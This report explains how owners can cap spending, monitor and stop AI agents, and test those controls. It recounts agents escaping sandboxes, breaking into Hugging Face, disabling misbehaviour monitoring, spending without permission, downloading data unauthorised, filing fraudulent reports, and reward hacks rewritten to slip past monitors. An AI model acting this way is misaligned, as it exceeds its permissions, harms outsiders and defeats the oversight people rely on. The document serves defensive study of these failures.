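The harness is the most convenient place for a limit, but the limit can fail if the harness malfunctions, is altered or is bypassed. If the harness crashes and restarts, a counter kept in memory resets to zero. An agent that can edit its own settings might raise the limit to finish its task. A thief who steals the agent's key can use it without running the owner's harness, so the limit doesn't apply.

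While testing TokenOps, its system for controlling what agents spend, Microsoft found that agents sharing a budget could exceed it when they ran as separate programs. A research agent and a summarising agent worked on the same task, and each kept its own count of spending, starting at zero. With a $2 budget, the two could spend $4 while every check passed. Microsoft fixed this by moving the count into one record that both agents read and update.

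AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends enforcing budgets outside the agent's loop, where nobody can bypass them by manipulating the agent's prompt. One such place is a gateway, and Bertram points out that a limit there also covers anything else that uses the same model, such as an experiment left running.

A gateway may also miss an agent's use, or count it against another agent's budget, if callers can choose the name they are counted under. Bertram therefore advises counting by an identity that the gateway can verify. Azure also keeps separate counters for each region, so a system that runs in two regions gets two allowances.

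Kelly, writing for Waxell, which sells a gateway for agents' tools, warns that an agent with its own cloud credentials can bypass a gateway and spend money by calling the cloud directly. The owner also has to remove or narrow those credentials. Within one account, a cap at the provider covers the most spending, because it counts every call made with the owner's key, including calls made by someone who stole it.

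### How old the billing data is

A hard cap can act as late as a budget alert if both rely on outdated spending figures. AWS typically updates the cost data in its Budgets tool every 8 to 12 hours, and warns customers that their costs may pass the threshold before they are notified.

Besides sending messages, AWS Budgets can be set by a customer to deny permission to create new resources once spending passes a threshold. This has to wait for the same data, though, so an agent may have been spending for hours before the block takes effect.

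Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes something closer to a true cap, a control that pauses new use of a service once estimated spending exceeds the limit. Google uses estimates because actual costs can take more than 24 hours to appear in its reports. The caps therefore act faster than its ordinary budgets, which use actual costs and only send alerts.

These caps cover two services for using AI models and agents and two for running other programs. Each cap applies to one service in one project for one calendar month, and customers who buy through a reseller cannot use them. Google Cloud warns that the caps do not take effect instantly and advises customers to set them slightly below the most they can afford.

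Google's *Billing* says the Gemini API, through which programs use Google's models, can take up to around ten minutes to enforce a project's spending cap, and that agent sessions may overrun the cap. Customers are responsible for anything they spend during the delay, according to Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*.

Google also caps monthly spending on each Gemini account according to the account's payment history, whether or not the customer asks for a limit. The cap is $250 for new paying accounts and rises to $2,000, then to between $20,000 and $100,000 or more. Accounts move up automatically when they qualify, so a customer who relies on the $250 limit may find it raised to $2,000.

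Prepaid credit can also act as a hard cap. Google normally deducts Gemini charges within minutes and stops service when the balance reaches zero, though a delay can push the balance below zero. Google recommends automatic reloading to avoid interruptions, but reloading removes the cap and keeps customers paying. The same feature cost Branden Jenkins $1,000 in a weekend. Customers can restore a cap by setting a monthly maximum for automatic reloads.

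Snowflake's *Cost management* (2025) describes an option to update budgets every hour on Snowflake, a platform for storing and analysing data. This gives more current figures but increases the budget's own computing costs.

### The accounting agent with a cap

Mandiant's figures for the accounting agent, about 250 calls a minute at $3.33 each, make it possible to compare these controls.

A program that checked spending against a $500 cap before every call would have allowed 150 calls and refused the next one, 36 seconds into the loop. If its spending figures had been ten minutes old, the agent would have made another 2,500 calls, at a cost of about $8,300, before the program stopped it.

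| Control | When it would act | Spent by then |
|---|---|---|
| $500 cap, checked before each call | After 36 seconds | $500 |
| $500 cap, with figures ten minutes old | After about 11 minutes | About $8,800 |
| $500 alert, with figures eight hours old | After the loop had ended | $50,000 |
| $100,000 monthly cap, with no other spending | Never | $50,000 |

All of these amounts assume that every call costs the same and that the agent makes calls at a steady pace. Mandiant reports more than 15,000 calls in less than an hour, so the actual pace was somewhat faster. If the agent had kept running until the eight-hour-old figures arrived, it would have spent about $400,000.

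A rate limit would have helped differently, by slowing the spending. At 20 calls a minute, the agent would have needed twelve and a half hours to make its 15,000 calls and would have spent about $4,000 an hour. That is still a lot of money, but a person might have stopped it after one or two hours. Churchill recommends both a total budget and a rate limit, checked before each paid action.

How low to set a cap depends on how much the cost of normal runs varies. In Smékal's experiments with routine bug fixes, cost typically varied by a factor of 1.34, so a cap at ten times the usual cost would almost never stop a normal run. But ten times the median cost of a *TraceLab* session is $6.10, which is less than the average. A cap at that level would have cut off sessions in which developers were getting useful work done. Open-ended work needs a looser cap, or one that a person can raise quickly.

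### AWS's layered limits

AWS recommends separate budgets for each cycle of the agent's loop, each task and each day. The cycle budget is meant to catch a runaway loop. The task budget limits the total work on one request, and the daily budget catches sustained high use across many requests. AWS recommends that a program check all three before a call, and does not consider a later alert a substitute.

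It also advises limiting tool calls separately, because the outside service may charge a fee and having the model read the result also costs money. Its third recommendation is to limit how fast the agent's history grows.

When spending nears a limit, the control can slow the agent down or stop it. AWS recommends slowing agents when overall use is high and stopping individual runaway sessions. This makes sense because a shop that gets twice as many customer questions as usual would rather answer them slowly than not at all, whereas a stuck agent would keep wasting money even if it were slowed.

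AWS's *Agent cost governance and continuous optimization* grades organisations on five levels. At level one, they discover overruns on the monthly bill. At level two, they have account budgets and basic alerts. Level three adds automatic cutoffs and budgets for each cycle, task and day. At level four, a team needs approval for changes that would raise an agent's costs, such as giving it an expensive tool.

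AWS gives no measurements of how much money these limits save. It names its own products as the way to enforce most of them, and it earns money when agents use its cloud. However, the case for checking a budget before each call does not depend on those products, because any gateway that handles the call can run the same check.

### Microsoft's TokenOps

Microsoft argues that a monthly cap cannot stop a single runaway run, because the month's total is known only after the run has finished. This is true when billing data is a day old, but less true for prepaid credit, which Google updates within minutes. Even with fresh data, a monthly cap has to leave room for a whole month's work, so an agent can make a $50,000 mistake without reaching it. When the cap is reached, every agent that shares it is stopped.

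TokenOps therefore gives each run its own budget. It labels every model call with its run, even when the run involves several agents in separate programs, and adds up the cost in one shared record. Microsoft breaks the cost of a run into the price of each call and the number of calls, which depends on how many steps the agents take in sequence and how many agents work in parallel.

Before each call, a small program compares the run's spending with its budget, then allows, changes or refuses the call. It follows fixed rules rather than relying on a model to decide whether to stop. Microsoft lists ten rules. One ends the run when it reaches its budget, and another shortens or refuses a call whose worst-case cost would exceed what remains. The rest target specific causes of high spending, including repeated actions, oversized tool results and too many simultaneous calls.

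TokenOps tries to redirect a run before stopping it. In Microsoft's demonstration, a research agent kept searching because its search results were garbled. At about 80% of the budget, TokenOps switched the agent to a cheaper model and instructed it to answer using the information it already had. When the run still reached its budget, TokenOps stopped it and would have refused further calls until a person resumed it.

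When agents run in separate programs, checking the shared record before every call adds a short delay. By default, TokenOps avoids this delay by reading a local copy and updating the shared record after the call, but this makes the limit less exact. If $3 remains and ten agents each start a $3 call at the same time, the run goes $27 over budget.

Microsoft compared runs with and without TokenOps in 27 scored trials, using two existing agent systems, browser-use and MetaGPT. With TokenOps, average spending fell from 6.8 cents a run to 1.4 cents, or 78.9%, and the number of runs that finished within the cap rose from 18 (67%) to 26 (96%).

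These runs were very small. One call by the accounting agent cost about 49 times as much as the average run without TokenOps. The comparison was with no control at all, so it doesn't show whether TokenOps does better than a simple dollar cap. Success was measured by finishing under the cap, which favors a system designed to keep runs under it.

The main uncertainty is how spending limits affect the quality of the work. An agent that switches to a cheaper model and stops searching may finish on budget with a worse answer, and Microsoft acknowledges that TokenOps cannot check whether an answer is right. Microsoft also gives no figures for how often TokenOps stops runs that should have continued. It has published the code, but it sells AI services through Azure and wrote the comparison that presents TokenOps as filling a gap left by other companies' tools.

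### How spending limits fail

A spending cap may be set too high to prevent a serious loss. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. Thieves stole its access keys and used Claude models through its account, running up $14,000 in charges in a single day. The agency had expected its own chatbot to cost less than $100. A $2,000 cap would have looked modest to most companies, but it would still have let the thieves spend more than twenty times the chatbot's expected cost.

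Limits can also interrupt useful work. Bertram explains that on Azure, an agent that exceeds its rate limit can continue when the next minute begins, but one that exceeds its quota must wait until it resets. A program that treats both refusals as temporary errors will keep retrying all day. If the quota is too low for a normal day's work, customers will go unanswered even though nothing has gone wrong.

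Google Cloud lets users manually lift a spending cap to finish a job. The cap then stays off for the rest of the month unless someone raises its amount. A team that lifts the cap for one urgent task early in the month may therefore have no cap for the next three weeks.

A spending cap may block work that is within budget. In *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED “monthly spending cap exceeded” despite cap set to ¥20,000* (2026), a Gemini user reported being locked out for about fifteen hours while the spending page showed ¥9,089, less than half the limit. This is one person's unexplained report, but a business that depends on an agent needs a way to keep working if its provider makes a mistake.

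When agents share a quota, one can exhaust it for all of them. Every project linked to a Gemini account stops when the account runs out of prepaid credit or reaches its monthly cap, so a faulty test agent could shut down the agent that answers customers. InfoQ recommends giving each agent workload its own cloud account. This prevents one workload from using up another's quota, but gives the owner more accounts to manage.

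Finally, an agent can spend money that the limit does not count. In May, an operator gave an agent full access to an AWS account and asked it to survey DN42, a network run by hobbyists. InfoQ reports that the agent chose five large machines, then deployed the same setup repeatedly. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. The hobbyists estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

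Kelly uses this case to show that a limit on model calls does not cover what an agent buys through its tools. Even Waxell's own budget feature counts model use but not the cloud bill. Kelly also cautions that the story comes from a network operator's write-up and the agent operator's own statements, and that nobody knows whether any alerts were in place. The case is therefore not evidence that a particular alert failed.

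AWS can refuse to create certain machines, or more than a set number of them, without waiting for billing data. According to InfoQ, its activity records show a new machine within minutes, while the cost appears about a day later. Google Cloud's spend caps don't shut down existing machines and storage, which continue to incur charges.

### What a quota can do about containment harm

Some containment harms grow with use, and a quota limits how large they can get. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reports thefts of AI access that cost companies more than $100,000 in a day, or about $69 a minute. If an account has a $2,000 cap but its spending figures are ten minutes old, a thief spending at that rate could spend about $2,700 before being cut off. The fastest known thief, who spent around $2,000 a minute, could spend $22,000. The cap reduces the loss in both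 cases, but the owner still has to replace the stolen key and find out what else it gave access to.

Quotas on actions can reduce harm to outsiders too. OpenAI's agents left roughly 18,000 posts on a dormant wiki, and a limit of ten posts per day would have left the wiki's volunteers with far less to delete. A limit on how many client records a bank's agent can open would reduce the number of people exposed if the agent copied the records. The limit has to count records rather than requests, because one database request may return thousands of records.

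Spending caps do little to prevent cheap leaks. Pogorelec reports that in Mandiant's test of a leak through an approved address, an AI assistant copied sensitive code to an outside account. At eleven cents a step, such a leak would cost $2.20 even if it took twenty steps, less than half of a $5 budget for fixing a bug.

Lower quotas do not solve this problem, because useful work and a serious leak may need the same few steps.

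## Watching an agent and stopping it in time

To tell a leak from useful work, somebody has to look at what the agent is doing as well as how much it uses.

### What to watch

The agent's actions are the most obvious thing to record, because every tool request passes through the harness. A log of commands and their results shows what the agent did but not always why. It may also miss programs the agent started and left running, since these no longer need the harness.

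A network monitor can also detect connections from those programs. Encryption usually hides the contents, so the monitor can record where data went and how much was sent, but not what it was. It can flag a huge upload to an unfamiliar address, but not a password sent to an approved website, because that looks like normal traffic.

Spending figures can reveal a problem whatever its cause, but they don't show what the agent was trying to do, and billing data may be hours old. A gateway that counts tokens as the agent uses them gives an earlier warning.

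Many models also write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act. Reading it can reveal a problem before any harm occurs. Forlini reports that the OpenAI model that paid from somebody else's cryptocurrency wallet had first written in its chain of thought a question about whether it had permission. Anyone reading that as it was written could have stopped the payment, which might have looked ordinary in a list of transactions.

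Written reasoning is not a complete record of what a model is doing, though. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends investing in monitoring this reasoning, but acknowledges that the method misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has found that models are becoming harder to monitor (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

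Organisations usually combine these signals because each has gaps. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes using one AI agent to review another's actions and reasoning, alongside ordinary security and network monitoring.

### Who reviews it

Checking an agent with a fixed rule takes the fewest resources. For example, a program can stop an agent after the same command has failed twenty times, without interpreting the command. But no simple rule can determine whether a customer wanted an agent to delete a particular folder. For that, a second model can compare the deletion with the customer's request, or a person can ask the customer.

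OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers of review for the company's own agents. The first uses *activation probes*, small programs that look for warning signs in a model's internal activity. A model then reviews the case, followed by an investigative agent and a further automated investigation, before people respond.

Automated reviewers sometimes fail too. When an OpenAI model downloaded 24 years of hospital data without permission, the model grading its work did not always treat this as a problem. On 6 October, another automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. Both models were grading answers, but a model monitoring for harm could fail in the same ways. Agents can also interfere with monitoring, as Rao (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system*. The owner should therefore run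 the monitor where the agent cannot change it.

### Before an action or after it

A monitor that reviews each action before it runs can block it, but the agent has to wait. If each check takes two seconds, an agent that takes a hundred steps will wait more than three minutes. In *asynchronous* review, the monitor checks actions after they run, so the agent doesn't have to wait, but the monitor may find harm only after it has happened.

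OpenAI offers customers an "auto-review" mode in Codex, in which a second model examines tool calls that need elevated permissions before they run, then blocks the risky ones or asks the user. OpenAI tried this reviewer on records of the Hugging Face intrusion and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. This suggests that many of the actions were recognisably dangerous before they ran, although flagging actions in old records is easier than stopping agents that can respond to being blocked.

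The other system, which OpenAI describes to developers in *Misalignment monitoring*, works asynchronously. It checks whether an agent is interpreting its user's instructions properly when the agent accesses or transfers sensitive data or makes destructive changes. The monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions, and can stop the conversation if it finds a possible problem.

All of OpenAI's examples concern containment harm. An agent that keeps retrying a broken tool may have interpreted its instructions correctly, so a developer can't rely on this system to detect a runaway bill.

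Coverage also depends on how the developer's software connects to the model. OpenAI monitors requests made through its Responses API, but it can stop a conversation automatically only if the software uses certain features that link one request to the next. Without those features, the developer can receive alerts but has to stop the agent manually. Setting up alerts does not turn on automatic stopping. The monitor does not cover the Chat Completions API, although other safety checks still apply there.

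When OpenAI blocks a request, the developer's software receives an error. OpenAI advises developers to stop sending actions for that conversation, save the records and have the person responsible review what the agent has done. The software should not retry automatically, as it might after an ordinary fault. An alert that OpenAI has paused a request confirms only that OpenAI registered a block, and a tool on the developer's own computer might still be running.

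Users of ChatGPT and Codex can sometimes resume a paused conversation after reading the findings. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* tells them to leave the task stopped if they cannot decide whether continuing is appropriate. Conversations stopped through the API cannot resume.

OpenAI acknowledges that this monitoring can miss problems and flag legitimate work, and that stopping a conversation does not undo what the agent has already done. It therefore tells developers to keep using their own safeguards, including human approval for consequential actions.

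### From signal to stop

A monitor has to detect a signal and raise an alert, and then somebody has to choose a response and carry it out. OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents that later broke into Hugging Face, and its account shows how a response can fail after the monitor has raised an alert.

In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents accessing the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual network activity. Staff traced it to agents taking a hacking test and found them exchanging messages through an internal software service. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

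The service failed under heavy agent activity late on 4 July. After another alert on 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and fixed the weaknesses they had found. But the response leaders did not know how significant the message board was, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

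An alert on 19 July finally led OpenAI to stop the tests, but stopping everything took longer. Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas used for messages. By 23 July, staff reported having shut down all work involving that family of models. They later found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July. Anyone planning to stop an agent therefore needs a list of its running copies, the programs it has started and the accounts it can use.

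OpenAI had monitors that read the written reasoning of its internal coding agents and covered a large majority of their work, but they did not run on these hacking tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That is plausible, since the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. However, OpenAI used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitor better at catching this kind of behaviour, so it might do worse on an incident that nobody has studied.

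The alert of 27 June shows that an earlier warning might not have been enough. OpenAI is now writing clearer rules about which alerts staff must escalate, which teams respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, letting the activity continue is no longer the default.

OpenAI is also building tools to halt every run of a particular test or type of agent, and to end tests automatically if nobody responds when paged. It wants severe cases to eventually trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person. In Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), Chris Krebs, a former director of the US cyber security agency CISA, suggests a simpler standard for other organisations: they should be able to spot an AI operating inside their network and shut it down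 fast.

### How fast the harm grows

If a loss grows at a rate *r* and it takes time *T* to get from the first signal to stopping the agent, the loss over that time is about *rT*. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor surfacing a problem, and gives them another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. At about $833 a minute, the accounting agent would have run up its entire $50,000 bill in that hour. A one-hour response would have been fast enough to prevent the Hugging Face breach if the first warning had come a day earlier.

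People can therefore be part of the response to a slow intrusion, but a program has to stop a fast runaway bill. In practice, problems have often gone unnoticed for much longer than an hour:

| Harm | When it happened | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Agents posting on a dormant wiki | From 24 May | A moderator, in June |
| Payment from somebody else's wallet | 26 June | OpenAI, in September |
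| Hugging Face intrusion | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July |
| Machines rented to survey a hobbyist network | May | The agent's operator, after about a day |
| Amazon's author-matching project | Over five months | Amazon, after five months |

OpenAI learned only on 20 July, a week after the Hugging Face intrusion ended, that its agents might be responsible. An alert about separate activity on OpenAI's own systems led to the discovery. The dates for the wiki come from SiliconANGLE.

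The four cases that OpenAI added to its disclosure page in mid-October all occurred in June, and OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September. It found these cases in old records, too late to interrupt the agents, though it could still notify victims and change its safeguards.

The most recent case on the page is from 6 October and was listed by 16 October, so OpenAI found it within ten days. This is weak evidence that its monitoring has become faster, because any October case that takes two months to find could not have appeared yet.

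### What monitoring can interrupt

Monitoring works best against harm that takes many steps. If an agent is copying a database one record at a time, stopping it halfway protects the other half of the records. Stopping an agent after its first ten posts on a website leaves little to clean up, and stopping one that is stuck in a loop saves the resources it would have used next.

AISI describes a hacking test that it had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, which triggered a security alert. AISI reports that the attempt did no damage and leaked no information. In a different kind of failure, agents in one of AISI's hacking tests took sustained action against real people. AISI then paused its riskiest tests and added real-time monitoring before resuming them, according to *Building a more secure environment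 for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

Monitoring can also reveal failures before many people depend on an agent. OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model trained for long-running tasks and saw kinds of failure that its tests had missed. It paused access and used those failures to build new tests, according to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). A business could give an agent to a few employees first and read its logs closely.

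A single harmful action is much harder to interrupt. An agent needs only one step to email a password, transfer cryptocurrency or delete a file that has no backup. A monitor that reviews actions afterwards can only record the harm, unless the agent's reasoning or earlier steps gave a warning. Such actions have to be reviewed before they run, or the agent should not have permission to take them.

The record can still show which password the company must replace and which customers it must tell, and it may help investigators work out whether the cause was a mistake or an attack. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* counts investigation after an incident as part of oversight, along with testing before use and monitoring during use. An owner who watches an agent live but keeps no logs would have little to investigate.

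### Spending signals and security signals

Cost teams and security teams collect different information. A cost team needs to know which department spent the money and whether the total fits the budget, so daily or monthly figures are often enough. A security team needs to know who logged in, what they opened and where data went. If someone steals an agent's key, the cost team may see only that the agent is busy, while the security team sees an unfamiliar caller but not how much the caller is spending.

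The clearest evidence that unusual resource use can reveal a breach comes from OpenAI's outage on 4 July. The agents had controlled the overloaded service since late June. Responders had received a security alert eight days before the outage, but they discovered the compromise only after the service failed. The outage itself added no proof of a break-in, but staff had to investigate it because the service had stopped working.

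This is one case, and the resource was a service's capacity, not money. Unusual use also has many innocent explanations, such as a large job. A sudden jump in use is therefore a good reason to check an agent's credentials and recent actions, but it is not enough to conclude that somebody has broken in.

Information can also fail to pass between technical teams. The leaders of the July response lacked information held by the team that saw the message board in May. OpenAI had treated misaligned behaviour mainly as a research question. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, it noted that some cases "don't look like traditional security incidents". Posts on a wiki may interest a researcher studying how agents cooperate but not seem urgent to anyone who could stop the agents.

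OpenAI now sends its automated alerts to both researchers and security engineers. Similarly, a smaller company could send alerts about sudden jumps in an agent's spending to whoever can cancel its keys, as well as to whoever pays the bill. OpenAI's developer alerts for API projects are configured separately from those for ChatGPT and Codex workspaces, so a security team that sets up only one will not receive alerts about the other.

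### What monitoring costs

Even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms, because harmful actions are rare. Suppose an agent takes a million steps and ten are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of harmful steps and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones will raise about 1,009 alarms, of which only nine are real. Checking every alarm for ten minutes would take one person more than four working weeks.

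A second reviewer can reduce this work. If it dismisses 99% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real alarms, about ten false alarms and eight real ones remain, which one person could check in three hours. However, this second review would cause one more harm to be missed. AISI revised one of its monitors several times to reduce false alarms, and still treats the number of cheating attempts the monitor finds as a minimum.

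False alarms also interrupt useful work, particularly if the conversation cannot resume. If this happens often, people may start dismissing alerts the way they click through permission requests.

Monitoring reduces privacy because the reviewer has to see much of what the agent sees. An email agent's log may contain messages from people who never agreed to let an AI or the company's security staff read them. Keeping logs longer helps investigators but exposes more data if the logs are stolen.

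Keeping less data makes it harder to explain why a monitor stopped a conversation. Some OpenAI customers have zero data retention, an arrangement under which OpenAI does not keep their requests in the usual way. If OpenAI's monitor stops one of their conversations, OpenAI cannot give a detailed explanation. These customers have to rely on their own records, and may have none if they chose the arrangement to avoid keeping sensitive text.

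Finally, monitoring uses computing power. In the *TraceLab* sessions, a typical step added about 1,100 tokens of new input and output. A model that reviewed only those tokens would cost fairly little, but it might miss a theft spread over fifty harmless-looking steps. Rereading the whole history at every step, at the same prices as the agent, would add roughly 60% to the bill.

An owner can save money on monitoring by using a cheaper model, or by reviewing closely only when the agent handles sensitive data or its spending jumps. The monitor also needs its own budget, and the owner has to decide what the agent does when that budget runs out. If the agent keeps running unmonitored, an attacker could use up the budget and then do the real damage. If the agent stops, an attacker can still shut it down by using up the budget, but can't use it unmonitored.

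## Fitting the controls to one agent and testing them

No single control covers every harm, so an owner has to combine several and test them. The table rates each kind of control against seven harms. The containment ratings follow advice from the six cyber security agencies, NVIDIA, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum. The spending ratings follow advice from AWS, Google, Microsoft and OWASP.

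| Harm | Sandbox and egress rules | Permissions | Quotas and caps | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escape from the agent's environment | Prevent | Limit | Do little | Detects |
| Leak of private data | Prevent, except through approved addresses | Prevent | Do little | Detects, often too late |
| Wrong change or deletion | Limit | Prevent | Do little | Detects |
| Runaway model use | Do little | Do little | Limit | Detects |
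| Unwanted machines or purchases | Limit | Prevent | Limit | Detects |
| Overloading someone else's service | Prevent, except at approved addresses | Limit | Limit | Detects |
| Use of a stolen key by an outsider | Do little | Limit | Limit | Detects |

A "prevent" rating is correct only if the control works and the owner can withhold the access without stopping the agent from doing its job. An agent that needs customer records for its job can still leak them, so its permissions only limit how many it can leak. Few of these ratings are based on measurements. Anthropic and Microsoft have tested some of their own controls, but most of the advice is based on professional judgement.

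To fit the table to a particular agent, its owner can start by crossing out the rows that don't apply. For instance, an agent that summarises public reports has no private data to leak.

### The DN42 bill

The agent that ran up a $6,531 cloud bill in about a day was meant to index DN42, a hobbyist network whose members practise running the technology behind the internet's backbone. Lan Tian, a member, describes the incident in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026).

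On 9 May, the agent asked the network's administrators to register it, because its instructions prevented it from writing code in shared repositories. It said its operator had set a deadline for the following week, when its AWS key would expire. Members told it to follow the registration guide and closed the request. The agent later filed a registration request in the usual form.

The agent had full access to an AWS account and chose five large machines, but their cost alone can't explain the bill. AWS's *EC2 RHEL Pricing* lists a machine with 32 processors at about 11 yuan (roughly $1.50) an hour in the Ningxia region of China. Even if each of the agent's machines was 50% larger, five of them would cost less than $300 for 24 hours, and prices don't vary twentyfold between regions.

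The operator said the agent had deployed the same template repeatedly. If every deployment created five more machines, about 23 sets running all day would account for the bill, or about 46 if the agent added them steadily through the day. Fewer sets would account for it if much of the bill came from other charges. Lan Tian also describes wasted outgoing traffic, which AWS charges for separately.

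Published advice would have applied at almost every step. Under least privilege, the operator would have given the agent a role that could start only the one small server the hobbyists thought was enough. The agencies also recommend human approval for actions with serious effects. An operator who saw a plan for five large servers might well have asked why a hobby project needed them.

Once the agent began deploying duplicates, a quota on the number of machines would have been the most useful control, because AWS can enforce it without waiting for billing data. With a quota of five, the agent would have cost its operator less than $300 that day, even with the same poor choice of machine.

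InfoQ reports that cloud billing lags by a day, so a budget alert would probably have come too late. An alert based on AWS's activity records could have warned the operator within minutes of the sixth machine starting.

The key had an expiry date, as the agencies advise, but it was up to a week away. A week at $6,531 a day would have cost about $46,000. AWS eventually reduced the bill to $1,894, but owners can't count on a 71% discount.

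### What the agent imposed on DN42's members

A port scan sends packets to computers on a network to find out which services they offer. Lan Tian says port scans are relatively common on DN42 and many members don't object to them, partly because a scan can reveal a misconfigured firewall. But one member suspected that the agent was preparing to break into computers.

The dn42 community's *Network / Port scans* advises announcing a scan on the mailing list beforehand and letting people opt out. It warns that members may find a scan very intrusive. Nobody can technically enforce these rules of politeness, although members can limit how much traffic they accept.

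The agent also took up members' time with requests they had to answer, and it built a website recording how people behaved in the network's chat channel. Some members responded with "tarpits", traps that keep an automated reader busy with useless text. An agent that approaches strangers may therefore meet people who deliberately waste its resources, even if nobody planned an attack. The operator shut the agent down after 24 hours.

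None of the AWS limits would have spared the members this trouble. The operator could have required approval before the agent posted or published anything, and limited how fast it sent packets to other people's computers. Handling opt-outs would have taken manual work, because DN42 has no standard way for members to signal that they want to opt out.

### Testing each control

A control may appear in an agent's settings and still fail. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that assessors of AI companies test live controls as well as read the policies that describe them. The owner of a single agent can test its controls too, preferably in a separate account so that the tests don't interrupt real work.

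To check a cap, the owner can set it very low, give the agent a task it cannot finish, and see when it stops. The overrun shows how late the cap took effect. If an agent that spends 20 cents a minute has a $1 cap and the final bill is $3, the cap was ten minutes late. The owner should also restart the agent partway through and run a second one alongside it, because a restart can reset the counter and separate programs may keep separate counts.

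Permissions take longer to check because someone must compare everything the agent's credentials allow with what its task requires. For the DN42 agent, that comparison would have been quick, since full access to a cloud account is clearly more than one small server needs. Charnock and colleagues also propose that assessors check whether an agent can obtain credentials, data or computing power beyond its task, and how it gets more access when it asks.

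The simplest way to test an egress rule is to try to reach a harmless blocked address from inside the sandbox with each of the agent's tools. Large AI developers have missed mistakes that this test would reveal. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic ran hacking tests on machines that had live internet access by mistake, and its models broke into the production systems of three organisations. One of Meta's models reached the internet because of a similar mistake and compromised another company's systems.

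The OpenAI models that escaped in July got out through a flaw in a supporting service, which a simple connection test would probably have missed. Charnock and colleagues suggest having capable models try to escape from production sandboxes to find such flaws, and measuring how long any successful escape goes undetected. Most businesses lack the staff to do this safely, so they may have to rely on their sandbox supplier's tests.

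Testing an alert means checking that it reaches a person who can stop the agent. The owner can trigger a harmless alert at night, time the response and record what the recipient decides to do. The decision matters because staff who received OpenAI's alert of 27 June let the hacking tests continue. Warnings can also get lost before they reach a person. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic has not extensively evaluated the summarising and human-review stages of its monitoring, and sometimes changes its filters without checking whether the new versions miss more.

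Tests should also cover false alarms. In July 2026, a fault at AWS made some customers' estimated bills jump from a few cents to billions of dollars, as Shanklin (2026) reports in *A bug in AWS has caused some customers' bills to spike*. Amazon said the estimates did not reflect actual charges. An automatic cutoff based on those estimates could have stopped agents that were working normally, so the owner needs to know how to restart an agent without permanently disabling its protection.

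### Testing a monitor

An owner can test a monitor by showing it examples of harmful behaviour and counting how many it flags. The result depends on how hard the examples are to detect. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitoring of model training reliably detected about 90% of known *reward hacks*, tricks that earn a high score without doing the task properly. Anthropic then had a model that could see the monitor's reasoning rewrite hacks repeatedly, and about 40% of them ended up below the severity threshold. Anthropic considers this second test unrealistically hard, but it shows that a single catch rate is a poor guide to how well a monitor will perform against a determined opponent.

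A monitor's catch rate also depends on what it can read. In METR's tests, monitors caught 52% of harmful behaviour on average without access to the agent's written reasoning and 80% with it. An owner whose monitor sees only actions should therefore not expect it to match a catch rate from a developer whose monitors also read the reasoning.

Coverage needs a separate check, because even an accurate monitor misses activity that never reaches it. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of its agents' traffic went unmonitored, but its reasoning monitors did not run on the hacking tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. Charnock and colleagues conclude that high coverage of one kind of activity can hide a serious gap in another. An owner should find out what kinds of activity the monitor misses, as well as how much.

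### Bringing in outside assessors

People who test controls they set up themselves may miss the same problems they missed during setup. One alternative is an *embedded assessment*, in which independent assessors work inside a company with access to its systems, staff and documents similar to what employees have. Charnock and colleagues, several of them at the research organisation GovAI, want the leading AI developers to start hosting these assessments now. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to doing so.

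METR ran the first one in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. The monitoring covered only agents running in Claude Code and missed calls made by *subagents* (agents that other agents start). METR also found that basic manipulation reliably fooled the monitors, and that a flaw in how the system labelled traffic could leave an agent's work largely unmonitored. METR called that flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which is good evidence that an outside assessor would have missed it.

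The investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face intrusion grew from two planned days on site to six, and the assessors' AI-assisted analysis cost roughly $400,000. They still could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessments run continuously, because companies constantly change their monitoring and permissions. They want assessors to examine at least monitoring, security controls and permissions, and model behaviour, and to publish detailed reports every quarter. A senior employee would be accountable for the company's response, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body.

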